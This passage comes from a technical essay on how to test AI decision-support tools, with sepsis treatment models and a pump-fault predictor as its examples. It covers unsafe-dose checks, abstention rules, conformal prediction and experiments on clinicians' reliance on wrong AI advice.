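|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid despite probable shortage | MAP 55 or lower, CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
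| Too much fluid | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, over 10 litres already accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Each row gives a test that a program can run on old records. The program finds every data point at which a patient was in the stated condition, then counts how often the clinicians gave the unsafe dose and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it. Festor and colleagues repeated the counts over a range of thresholds because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. For three of the hazards, the tool recommended the unsafe dose significantly less often than the clinicians gave it, but the difference was not significant for patients who probably lacked fluid.

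The team then retrained the tool with an extra penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Clinicians had made one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or about 2.2 per cent. The original tool recommended one at 20,079 points and the retrained tool at 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians. The retrained tool recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because it now recommended treatment for low blood pressure that the original had left untreated. Its estimated value was 90, down from 99.5 for the original tool and compared with 0 for the clinicians, but some fall was inevitable because the new score included the penalties.

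The retrained tool still made nearly 19,000 recommendations that its developers had defined as unsafe. Penalizing a dose in training makes the tool less likely to recommend it but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule could have blocked all of these recommendations, though some might have been right. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately keep blood pressure high after a bleed around the brain. It would be reasonable to stop the tool from recommending doses defined as unsafe and let a doctor decide whether a patient is an exception.

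The comparison with clinicians is weaker evidence than it appears from the counts. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have had good reasons that aren't in the records, and that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. If doctors had stopped active treatment, not giving drugs for low blood pressure would count as their mistake. The statistical test also treated data points as independent, although many came from the same patients. The retraining results came from the training data, so they don't show how well the tool would work on new patients.

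Most of these cases were also within the tool's range. A blood pressure of 50 breaches a limit, but the AI Clinician was trained on data from many patients with low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues usefully tested for dangerous recommendations, but they did not test how the tool responds to a broken pressure sensor or a kind of patient absent from its training data.

Three later studies built on this work. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) describes a method that uses limits on vital signs as constraints in training. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave doctors invented unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward. Wu and colleagues applied two of the hazard rules to newer records and got the opposite of the 2022 result. Their version of the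 AI Clinician overdosed patients with high blood pressure in 2.34 per cent of decisions, against 0.19 per cent for clinicians, and it also underdosed slightly more often. They used different patients and dose levels, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but whether the tool is "safer than clinicians" clearly depends on such choices.

Wu and colleagues' own tool, SepsisAgent, had the lowest overdose rate, 0.14 per cent, but its advantage over the clinicians was tiny in absolute terms. The test covered 725 stays, and patients in the dataset had about 12 decisions each, so the rates correspond to roughly 12 overdoses for SepsisAgent and 16 for the clinicians.

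In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested whether a model can learn to undertreat from the records of dying patients. They changed only the level of lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen, in real patient records. Guidelines call for stronger treatment as lactate rises, but a model that learned by imitating clinicians reduced treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels, probably because it had learned from patients whose doctors had switched to comfort care. In another test, they lowered blood pressure, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. The model increased the vasopressor dose by almost the same amount in both cases, although the combination is much more dangerous.

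This model had scored better than a rival on both standard measures, matching the clinicians' doses more closely and having a slightly higher estimated value. But the rival passed the altered-input tests. Ren and Liao designed the rival themselves, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Changing only one value can also create a patient who could not exist, and a strange response to such a patient may not matter. Still, it is hard to think of a good reason for the recommended treatment to weaken as lactate rises through the moderate range.

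### When the tool should abstain

So far, testers have decided in advance which cases call for abstention. The tool also needs a rule for cases in which the inputs are acceptable but the answer is doubtful. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs *E* and an abstention costs *A*. If the tool's best answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, answering costs *e* × *E* on average. The tool should therefore abstain when

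*e* > *A* ÷ *E*

If sending a technician costs £200 and a wrong recommendation costs £4,000, the tool should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5 per cent.

Usually, one kind of error costs more than another. Suppose a missed fault costs £20,000 and a needless replacement £2,000, and let *q* be the probability that the bearing is faulty. On average, "continue" costs £20,000 × *q* and "replace" costs £2,000 × (1 − *q*). An inspection costs £200, so it is the cheapest option for any *q* between 1 and 90 per cent. In the test of 10,000 in-range cases, only 39 per cent of the tool's replacement recommendations were correct. Under this rule, a technician would check many of those pumps with a meter before anyone opened them. The £200 should also include the expected cost of the technician's own mistakes, which would narrow the range a little.

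The lower the threshold, the fewer cases the tool answers and the fewer errors it makes in them. It made 304 errors in the in-range test. Suppose that it ranks the cases by its own confidence and passes the least certain ones to a person:

| Cases answered | Cases referred | Errors left | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 304 | 3.0% |
| 9,500 | 500 | 104 | 1.1% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 34 | 0.4% |

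The first 500 referrals remove 200 errors, but the next 1,500 remove only 70. At some point, the technicians' time is better used elsewhere. A table like this also shows whether the tool's confidence is related to its errors. If it weren't, the error rate would stay at about 3 per cent however many cases the tool referred.

Chow's rule requires the tool to estimate *e* correctly. A tool is *calibrated* if it is wrong in about 5 per cent of the cases where it estimates a 5 per cent chance of error, and likewise for other percentages. But a tool that is calibrated on in-range cases can be far too confident outside its range. On pump 3, for example, it may estimate a 0.1 per cent chance of error and output "continue". PIC/S's draft Annex 22 suggests an "undecided" outcome for low confidence, but that would not help here either, because the tool's confidence would be high.

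Abstaining can also be dangerous if nobody responds. The 2026 review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends that any future tool for steroid treatment put an explicit time limit on advice to defer. At the pump station, the plant could set a deadline for the technician's inspection. If the technician misses it, the control system would switch to the standby pump under a rule the engineers have approved.

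### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To catch the loose sensor, developers can add a detector, a program that measures how much a new case differs from those used to build and test the tool. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are out of range, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the in-range cases.

| | Out of specification | In range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
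| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 15 per cent of the flagged cases are out of specification. If each check takes 20 minutes, the 495 needless referrals take 165 hours, and technicians who repeatedly find nothing wrong may start to check less carefully. Ten out-of-specification cases still reach the tool and get a recommendation that looks like any other.

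The 90 per cent also depends on which cases the testers included. If 80 of the 100 cases had missing values and 20 had loose sensors, the detector could have caught all 80 missing values and only half of the loose sensors. At a plant where loose sensors are the main problem, the detector would catch closer to 50 per cent.

*Conformal prediction* is a method for setting cut-offs with a mathematical guarantee. Developers set aside calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. They score each case by how badly the right answer fits the model, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 95 per cent, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. For a new pump, the tool scores both "faulty" and "sound" and keeps each answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. It makes a recommendation if exactly one answer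 remains and otherwise abstains.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked together with the calibration scores. It therefore has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the cut-off, so the remaining answers include the right one at least 95 per cent of the time. For *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will abstain more often.

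Statisticians call the condition *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change the probabilities. The loose sensor violates it. The right answer for pump 3 is "faulty", but at a reading of 1 the model gives that answer almost no probability, so the answer's score ranks near the top every time. The tool therefore rules out "faulty", leaving only "sound", and outputs "continue" even though the 95 per cent guarantee does not apply. A new make of pump or a different maintenance schedule can also invalidate the guarantee without any sign in the output.

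Even when the condition holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all cases. Since only 2 per cent of the bearings are faulty, a tool that always answered "sound" would be right 98 per cent of the time and would miss every fault. Developers can prevent this by setting separate cut-offs for faulty and sound bearings, if they have enough faulty examples.

Conformal methods can also detect out-of-range cases by flagging any case that is stranger than 95 per cent of the calibration cases. The guarantee then limits needless referrals to about 5 per cent of in-range cases. Testers still have to measure what share of out-of-range cases the detector catches, because the guarantee doesn't cover that.

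*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which uses this approach to predict sepsis but doesn't recommend treatment. It compares each patient with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients and gives the result "indeterminate" if the match is too poor. The study used records of 515,720 patients from two American healthcare systems. COMPOSER gave an indeterminate result for roughly 20 per cent of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8 per cent of those from patients with it. In the second hospital's intensive care unit, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a unit with 20 patients, that would mean a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

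Not all of this improvement came from abstention, because COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the ordinary network. Abstention seems to cause few missed cases. Typically, about 1 per cent of septic patients had every relevant window rejected. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate patients differently from low-risk ones. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data could prompt a new blood test. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes the tool in hospital use, where it still rejects data-entry errors and unfamiliar cases.

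### Tools built on large language models

The pump tool reads a fixed list of numbers, so testers can write down the permitted range of each. A tool built on a large language model might read a maintenance log, a nurse's notes or an email that someone pasted in by mistake. Nobody can write down a permitted range for free text, and the same facts worded differently may lead to a different recommendation.

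The output is equally hard to keep within limits. TORTUS, a British company, makes an AI scribe that turns medical consultations into notes. Its developers worried that invented content could take the scribe beyond its intended purpose and influence treatment. They report their tests in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection that the UK medicines regulator published but did not write. In artificial consultations, a filter reduced such content from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent of the pieces of text in the notes, a drop of about 86 per cent. In real consultations, the filter reduced it from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent, a drop of about 55 per cent. The real-world figure is probably more useful, because a company testing its own product has some incentive to make it look good.

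Language models can abstain in words, but some do so far more often than others. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. On Chow's reckoning, however, the newer model is better unless an abstention is at least 96 per cent as bad as an error, which would be an unreasonable assumption in most high-stakes work.

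More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions without a proper answer and found that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult expert questions, the first models tested got fewer than 15 per cent right and had calibration errors above 70 per cent, because they gave wrong answers with high confidence. All these models now have successors, and none of the tests involved pumps or patients, so a buyer would need to test the exact version it plans to use.

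Some tests do not let the model abstain. When Wu and colleagues compared language models on sepsis treatment in 2026, each model had to choose one of 25 dose combinations. OpenAI's o3 chose an extreme overdose in 1.57 per cent of decisions, but nobody can tell from this whether it would have passed those patients to a doctor if it could. Testers could also run each case many times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. That would expose some guesses, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would still appear certain.

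### The case nobody thought of

All these tests start from imagined cases or existing data, which limits what a good result can prove. If a tool handles 3,000 invented cases without a failure, the 3/*n* bound doesn't show that it will fail in fewer than one in a thousand real ones. The bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will encounter, and nobody can draw a random sample of surprises. Testers can ask fitters and operators about odd events and add every real surprise to the test set, but they can't calculate how many are left.

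The data itself may also have unforeseen problems. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied the common practice of sorting medical records into fixed blocks of time, as the AI Clinician's developers did. If a nurse measures a patient's blood sugar and then changes the insulin dose within the same block, the processed record can show the dose before the measurement that prompted it. In real intensive-care records, this happened to more than 70 per cent of such pairs of measurements and dose changes.

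To see how this affects a treatment tool, Frost and colleagues trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated diabetics and then let them treat those simulated patients. When trained on data in four-hour blocks, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. But when the researchers used the usual evaluation method, testing these algorithms on records with the same blocks, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results in the simulator. The size of the effect may differ for real patients or for sepsis. Adding more test cases in the same format wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the training and test data shared the flaw. Of the 50 studies of such medical tools that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated the tool only on historical records, and three tested it prospectively on people.

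## Testing the person and the tool together

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the person who receives it rejects it and does the right thing instead. The rate of harm therefore depends on the people as well as the tool. When there are only two choices, such as "replace the bearing" and "continue", the rate of wrong actions is

*h* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

where *e* is the chance that the tool is wrong, *a* is the chance that the person accepts a wrong recommendation, and *r* is the chance that the person rejects a right one. A silent trial or a test on old records gives an estimate of *e*. It reveals nothing about *a* or *r*, because nobody who could act on the recommendations saw them.

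These two unknowns can determine whether human approval helps. In the test of 10,000 pump cases, the tool caught 190 of the 200 faulty bearings and missed 10. If supervisors accept half of the ten wrong recommendations to continue and reject 2 per cent of the 190 right recommendations to replace, about nine faulty bearings stay in service, one fewer than if they had always followed the tool. But if supervisors accept nine of the ten and reject 5 per cent of the 190, about 18 stay in service. Rejecting 5 per cent is quite plausible, since most of this tool's replacement recommendations are false alarms.

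A more accurate tool may not reduce harm in proportion. If the tool's error rate, *e*, falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, but people check less carefully and the share of wrong recommendations they accept, *a*, rises from 40 to 80 per cent, then *e* × *a* stays at 1.2 per cent.

When there are more than two choices, a person can reject a wrong dose and prescribe another wrong dose, so testers need to record the final action as well as whether the person agreed. They also need to know what people would have done without the tool. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but a random draw decided whether the doctor saw them. When the assistant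 was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8 per cent if not.

Many of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points is an estimate of how many the assistant caused, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, naming the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. Some of the researchers worked for the tool's maker, and the doctors without the assistant had no other reference material.

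### Wrong suggestions for radiologists and doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate, though experience helped. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

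Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did. Researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. Doctors who received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. Since both groups had access to GPT-4o, the difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones. Newer models probably make fewer errors, which lowers *e*, but the remaining errors may be just as convincing.

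In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The design of the larger and more realistic experiments therefore deserves close attention.

### Misleading predictions for nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed 10 historical intensive-care patients from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Depending on the case, participants saw no AI output, a percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. The percentage was a prediction,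 though participants may have treated it as a recommendation.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by Morey, Rayo and Woods, reports that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

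Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent if, for example, the score is the gap between nurses' average rating for emergencies and their average for other patients. Without AI, nurses might give emergencies a 7 and the others a 3, a gap of 4. If misleading predictions change these ratings to 4.6 and 5.4, the gap is −0.8, which is 120 per cent worse. A fall of 100 per cent would mean that both groups got the same average rating, and a larger fall means that nurses rated emergencies lower than other patients on average.

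The algorithm did badly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily without AI. When nurses saw misleading predictions for these routine cases, they rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the algorithm.

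The researchers therefore propose two minimum requirements for testing AI in safety-critical work. Testers should measure people and AI together, and use a range of challenging cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They should also look at the results for each level of AI performance separately, because an average can hide a disastrous result. If a tool improves performance by 60 per cent in nine cases and reduces it by 110 per cent in the tenth, the average is still a gain of 43 per cent.

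The experiment is a limited guide to hospital practice. Nearly all the participants were students, and they could not examine the patient or call a colleague. Morey and colleagues say that, in general, years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether that holds here. The figures also describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show what happens with ordinary ones.

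### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulation by Festor and colleagues. Each of the 38 doctors saw six simulated patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI tool's recommendation and could then revise the doses. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. A safe one always came first so that the doctors would start with some trust in the tool. The briefing said that the tool had done well on historical data but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

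Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. That makes *a* about 17 per cent, with a plausible range of 9 to 25. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92 per cent, which includes doctors who asked for a second opinion, because they reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. But doctors wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they had seen any recommendation, so a request doesn't show that they had noticed the danger, although the share rose to 57 per cent after an unsafe recommendation.

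In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. The attempts failed 95 per cent of the time, but two junior doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation gave in. A maintenance supervisor who wants to stop a pump may well face similar pressure from colleagues.

Doctors can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. The researchers measured this as

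influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans 0.10 units, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and prescribes 0.18 has moved a fifth of the way towards it, which gives a score of 0.2. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Since an extreme dose is further away, moving the same fraction towards it means a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. Fluid doses showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 40 ml an hour after unsafe recommendations and 80 after safe ones. A test that recorded only whether doctors agreed with the tool would not have shown how far their doses moved.

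Stopping 29 per cent of safe recommendations matters too. If 2 per cent of a real tool's recommendations were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did in the simulation, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. The 29 per cent isn't an estimate of *r*, though, because a doctor who stops a safe dose may prescribe another that is just as good.

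### Doctors who improved poor advice

Real tools usually make subtler mistakes than an extreme overdose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested such mistakes with a real model. Using off-policy evaluation on the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the model would have led to better outcomes than the clinicians' decisions. But the advantage disappeared for some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

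They then gave 228 American critical-care doctors four to six complex cases each. For each case, the doctor chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans, most of them laid out on a grid of fluid and vasopressor amounts. Five experts who had not seen the model's output had rated every plan, and those with the highest rating counted as "optimal". Each doctor decided one randomly chosen case without advice and received advice in one of three formats for the rest.

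| What the doctor saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation scored 56.3 per cent, far above the 31.8 per cent they would have scored by always following it. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply accept whatever a tool recommends. It is much weaker evidence that the tool helped. Doctors who ignored it would also have scored well above 31.8 per cent, and the difference between 56.3 per cent and the 47.1 per cent scored without advice was not statistically significant.

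Doctors who saw the single recommendation still chose that exact plan more often, 26.8 per cent of the time compared with 8.0 per cent for doctors without advice, and they were drawn to poor recommendations about as strongly as to good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, 38.8 per cent chose a plan one step away on the grid, up from 25.5 per cent without advice. A doctor might, for instance, accept the recommended amount of fluid but change the vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

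Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that an unexpected recommendation made doctors re-examine the case. Their explanation remains tentative, because only seven of the 158 doctors who left comments wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look again. Five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Adaptation works only when the right answer lies near the advice. If a tool recommends ten times the right dose, a doctor who moves a fifth of the way from the right dose towards that figure still gives nearly three times what the patient needs.

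### Why the results differ

The experiments by Morey, Festor, Sivaraman and their colleagues measured different things, so their main figures are not directly comparable. The nursing study compared ratings with and without misleading predictions, the simulated ward measured whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose, and the sepsis study counted choices that experts considered best. A doctor in the sepsis study who did not choose the best plan may still have chosen a safe one. The 56.3 per cent is an average over good and poor advice.

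Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how easy the error was to see. An intensive-care doctor can recognise an extreme vasopressor dose without much thought, but a risk of 10 per cent looks ordinary even when the patient is deteriorating. The doctors in the simulated ward had also chosen their own doses before seeing the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. In the other two experiments, the researchers measured unaided judgement on separate cases. The participants in both sepsis experiments were practising doctors who had worked in intensive care, though about half of those in the simulated ward had done so for less than five years. Most of the nursing participants were undergraduates.

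No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Which comparison suits a plant manager depends on the failure. The recommendation "Raise the alarm limit to 15" resembles an extreme dose, and an experienced engineer would probably stop it. The recommendation to continue on pump 3, next to a steady reading of 1, looks more like the misleading percentage in the nursing study.

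### What explanations change

In the nursing experiment, adding annotations to the tool's percentage made no significant difference, though many designers hope that explanations will help people catch more errors. The annotations could in principle have exposed a misleading percentage by pointing to data that contradicted it. Ohio State University quotes Rayo as saying that the solid red bar showing the percentage "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without a percentage helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, as the percentage did, but the effect was weaker.

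The simulated ward experiment also tested explanations. The screen showed how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most influential inputs and three influential examples from the training data. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors. These doctors appear to be the half of the original 38 whose eye movements the glasses tracked successfully, so the analysis is not an independent replication.

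The doctors looked at the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones, and almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They didn't look noticeably more at the explanations, though 19 doctors were too few to rule out a modest increase. They also didn't go back to the chart or monitor more often to check what was wrong. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much the doctor looked at it. User surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether explanations work. Every doctor had explanations on the screen, so the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without explanations.

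Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, with or without a diagnosis from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers infer that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

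Their own figures give little support to that inference. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain answer. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists gave it between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. These percentages come from only four to seven cases per format, because GPT-4 got most of the 20 cases right.

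Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4 slightly more accurate, with 16 correct diagnoses instead of 15. The benefit for radiologists remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the output, but not when they compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Explanations may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. That would be useful, but it would lower *r*, not *a*. An organisation that relies on explanations to expose errors should test its own display with wrong recommendations.

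### Planted errors and real errors

In the simulated ward, one recommendation in three was unsafe. No hospital would buy a tool with that error rate, so the total number of wrong decisions in the test can't be used to predict the total in practice. But testers plant errors to measure *a*, the chance that a person accepts a wrong recommendation, and they can then multiply *a* by the tool's real error rate. If *a* is 17 per cent and 2 per cent of real recommendations are unsafe, people will accept about three or four unsafe ones in every 1,000 recommendations.

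A harder version of the objection is that *a* itself may depend on how common errors are. Someone who sees two absurd doses in an hour will become suspicious, while a supervisor who has seen 900 correct recommendations in a row may stop checking. In that case, a test with many planted errors makes people look more careful than they are in practice. The test could also make them look less careful, because people who use a tool for months may learn where it fails, and planted errors may be more convincing than real ones. Testers can check whether *a* changes by giving groups different shares of wrong recommendations and placing some errors after a long run of correct ones. They should also take as many planted errors as possible from the tool's recorded mistakes.

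Waiting for real errors is rarely practical. If people accept about half of wrong recommendations, testers need about 100 independent decisions on wrong recommendations to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At an error rate of 3 per cent, they would have to observe about 3,300 decisions to get those 100. Only one in 950 of the pump tool's "continue" recommendations is wrong, so they would have to observe about 95,000, and some of the errors would leave a failing pump running.

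Trials in ordinary use can measure the overall effect instead. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the radiologists do not appear to have missed more by relying on it. This is stronger evidence of benefit than any simulation can provide. But an average over 106,000 women is little help in predicting what radiologists would do if a rare fault made the AI badly wrong, and only planted errors can test that safely.

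### A protocol with four kinds of case

A joint test at the pump station should cover cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, inside and outside its specified range.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In range | Worn bearing, "replace the bearing" | Worn bearing that still reads 5, "continue" |
| Out of specification | Loose sensor, tool abstains | Loose sensor, "continue" |

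Suppose the company recruits 80 operators and supervisors from its sites and randomly gives half of them the tool. Everyone judges the same 100 cases over several shifts, with the same screens, interruptions and time limits as in normal work. The tool is right in 85 in-range cases and wrong in five. In the ten out-of-specification cases, it abstains five times and gives a wrong recommendation five times. Only one case in ten comes with wrong advice, which keeps the participants from expecting it. The testers establish the right answers beforehand. They record each final action, the time it took and any request for help, and explain the planted errors to participants afterwards.

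With 40 people using the tool, each kind of case that appears five times yields 200 decisions. These are worth fewer than 200 independent ones, because a careless supervisor tends to be careless every time. If each person makes *m* decisions and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the effective number is

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between the same person's decisions when they planned their experiment. With five decisions per person, 200 decisions would then give as much information as 77 to 143 independent ones. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving the same people more cases.

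The next table shows invented results, with the frequency of each kind of case in real use.

| Kind of case | Wrong decisions with the tool | Wrong decisions without it | Cases per 10,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range, tool right | 1% | 2% | 9,603 |
| In range, tool wrong | 40% | 15% | 297 |
| Out of specification, tool abstains | 10% | 20% | 90 |
| Out of specification, tool wrong | 70% | 20% | 10 |

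Across the 100 test cases, people made wrong decisions more often with the tool (6.9 per cent) than without it (4.5 per cent). Weighting the cases by how often they occur in practice reverses the result, giving 231 wrong decisions per 10,000 cases with the tool and 257 without it. Neither total shows that seven in ten people leave a pump running when its sensor is loose and the tool outputs "continue". The plant should set a limit for each row before the test and report each row separately, since a seized pump could cost more than all the needless replacements together. Within each row, it should count missed faults separately from needless replacements.

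Testers should also compare subgroups, as they do when they test the tool alone. In the experiment *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial bias, but prescriptive recommendations from a biased algorithm led them to choose the police more often in emergencies involving African Americans. At the plant, the testers might compare night shifts with day shifts, or new operators with experienced ones. Under *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI decision support in hospitals, evaluators record such conditions at the start, including the urgency of the task, the users' experience and the organisation's training. A manager at another site can then judge whether the results are likely to apply there.

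After these results, the plant might fit a second sensor to each pump and test again. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such fixes alone, because every test misses some failures and a fix can create new ones. The repeat test should include faults that the operators and the tool's developers have not seen before, such as a swapped cable or a sensor that drifts slowly, to find out whether people notice kinds of error nobody has warned them about.

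## Keeping human judgement independent of the recommendation

A reviewer adds most when his or her mistakes fall on different cases from the tool's. Suppose that the pump tool errs in 5 per cent of cases and that a supervisor, working alone, errs in 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the supervisor is no more likely to err on the cases the tool gets wrong than on any others. Both then err together in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of cases. If their errors tend to coincide, the figure is higher:

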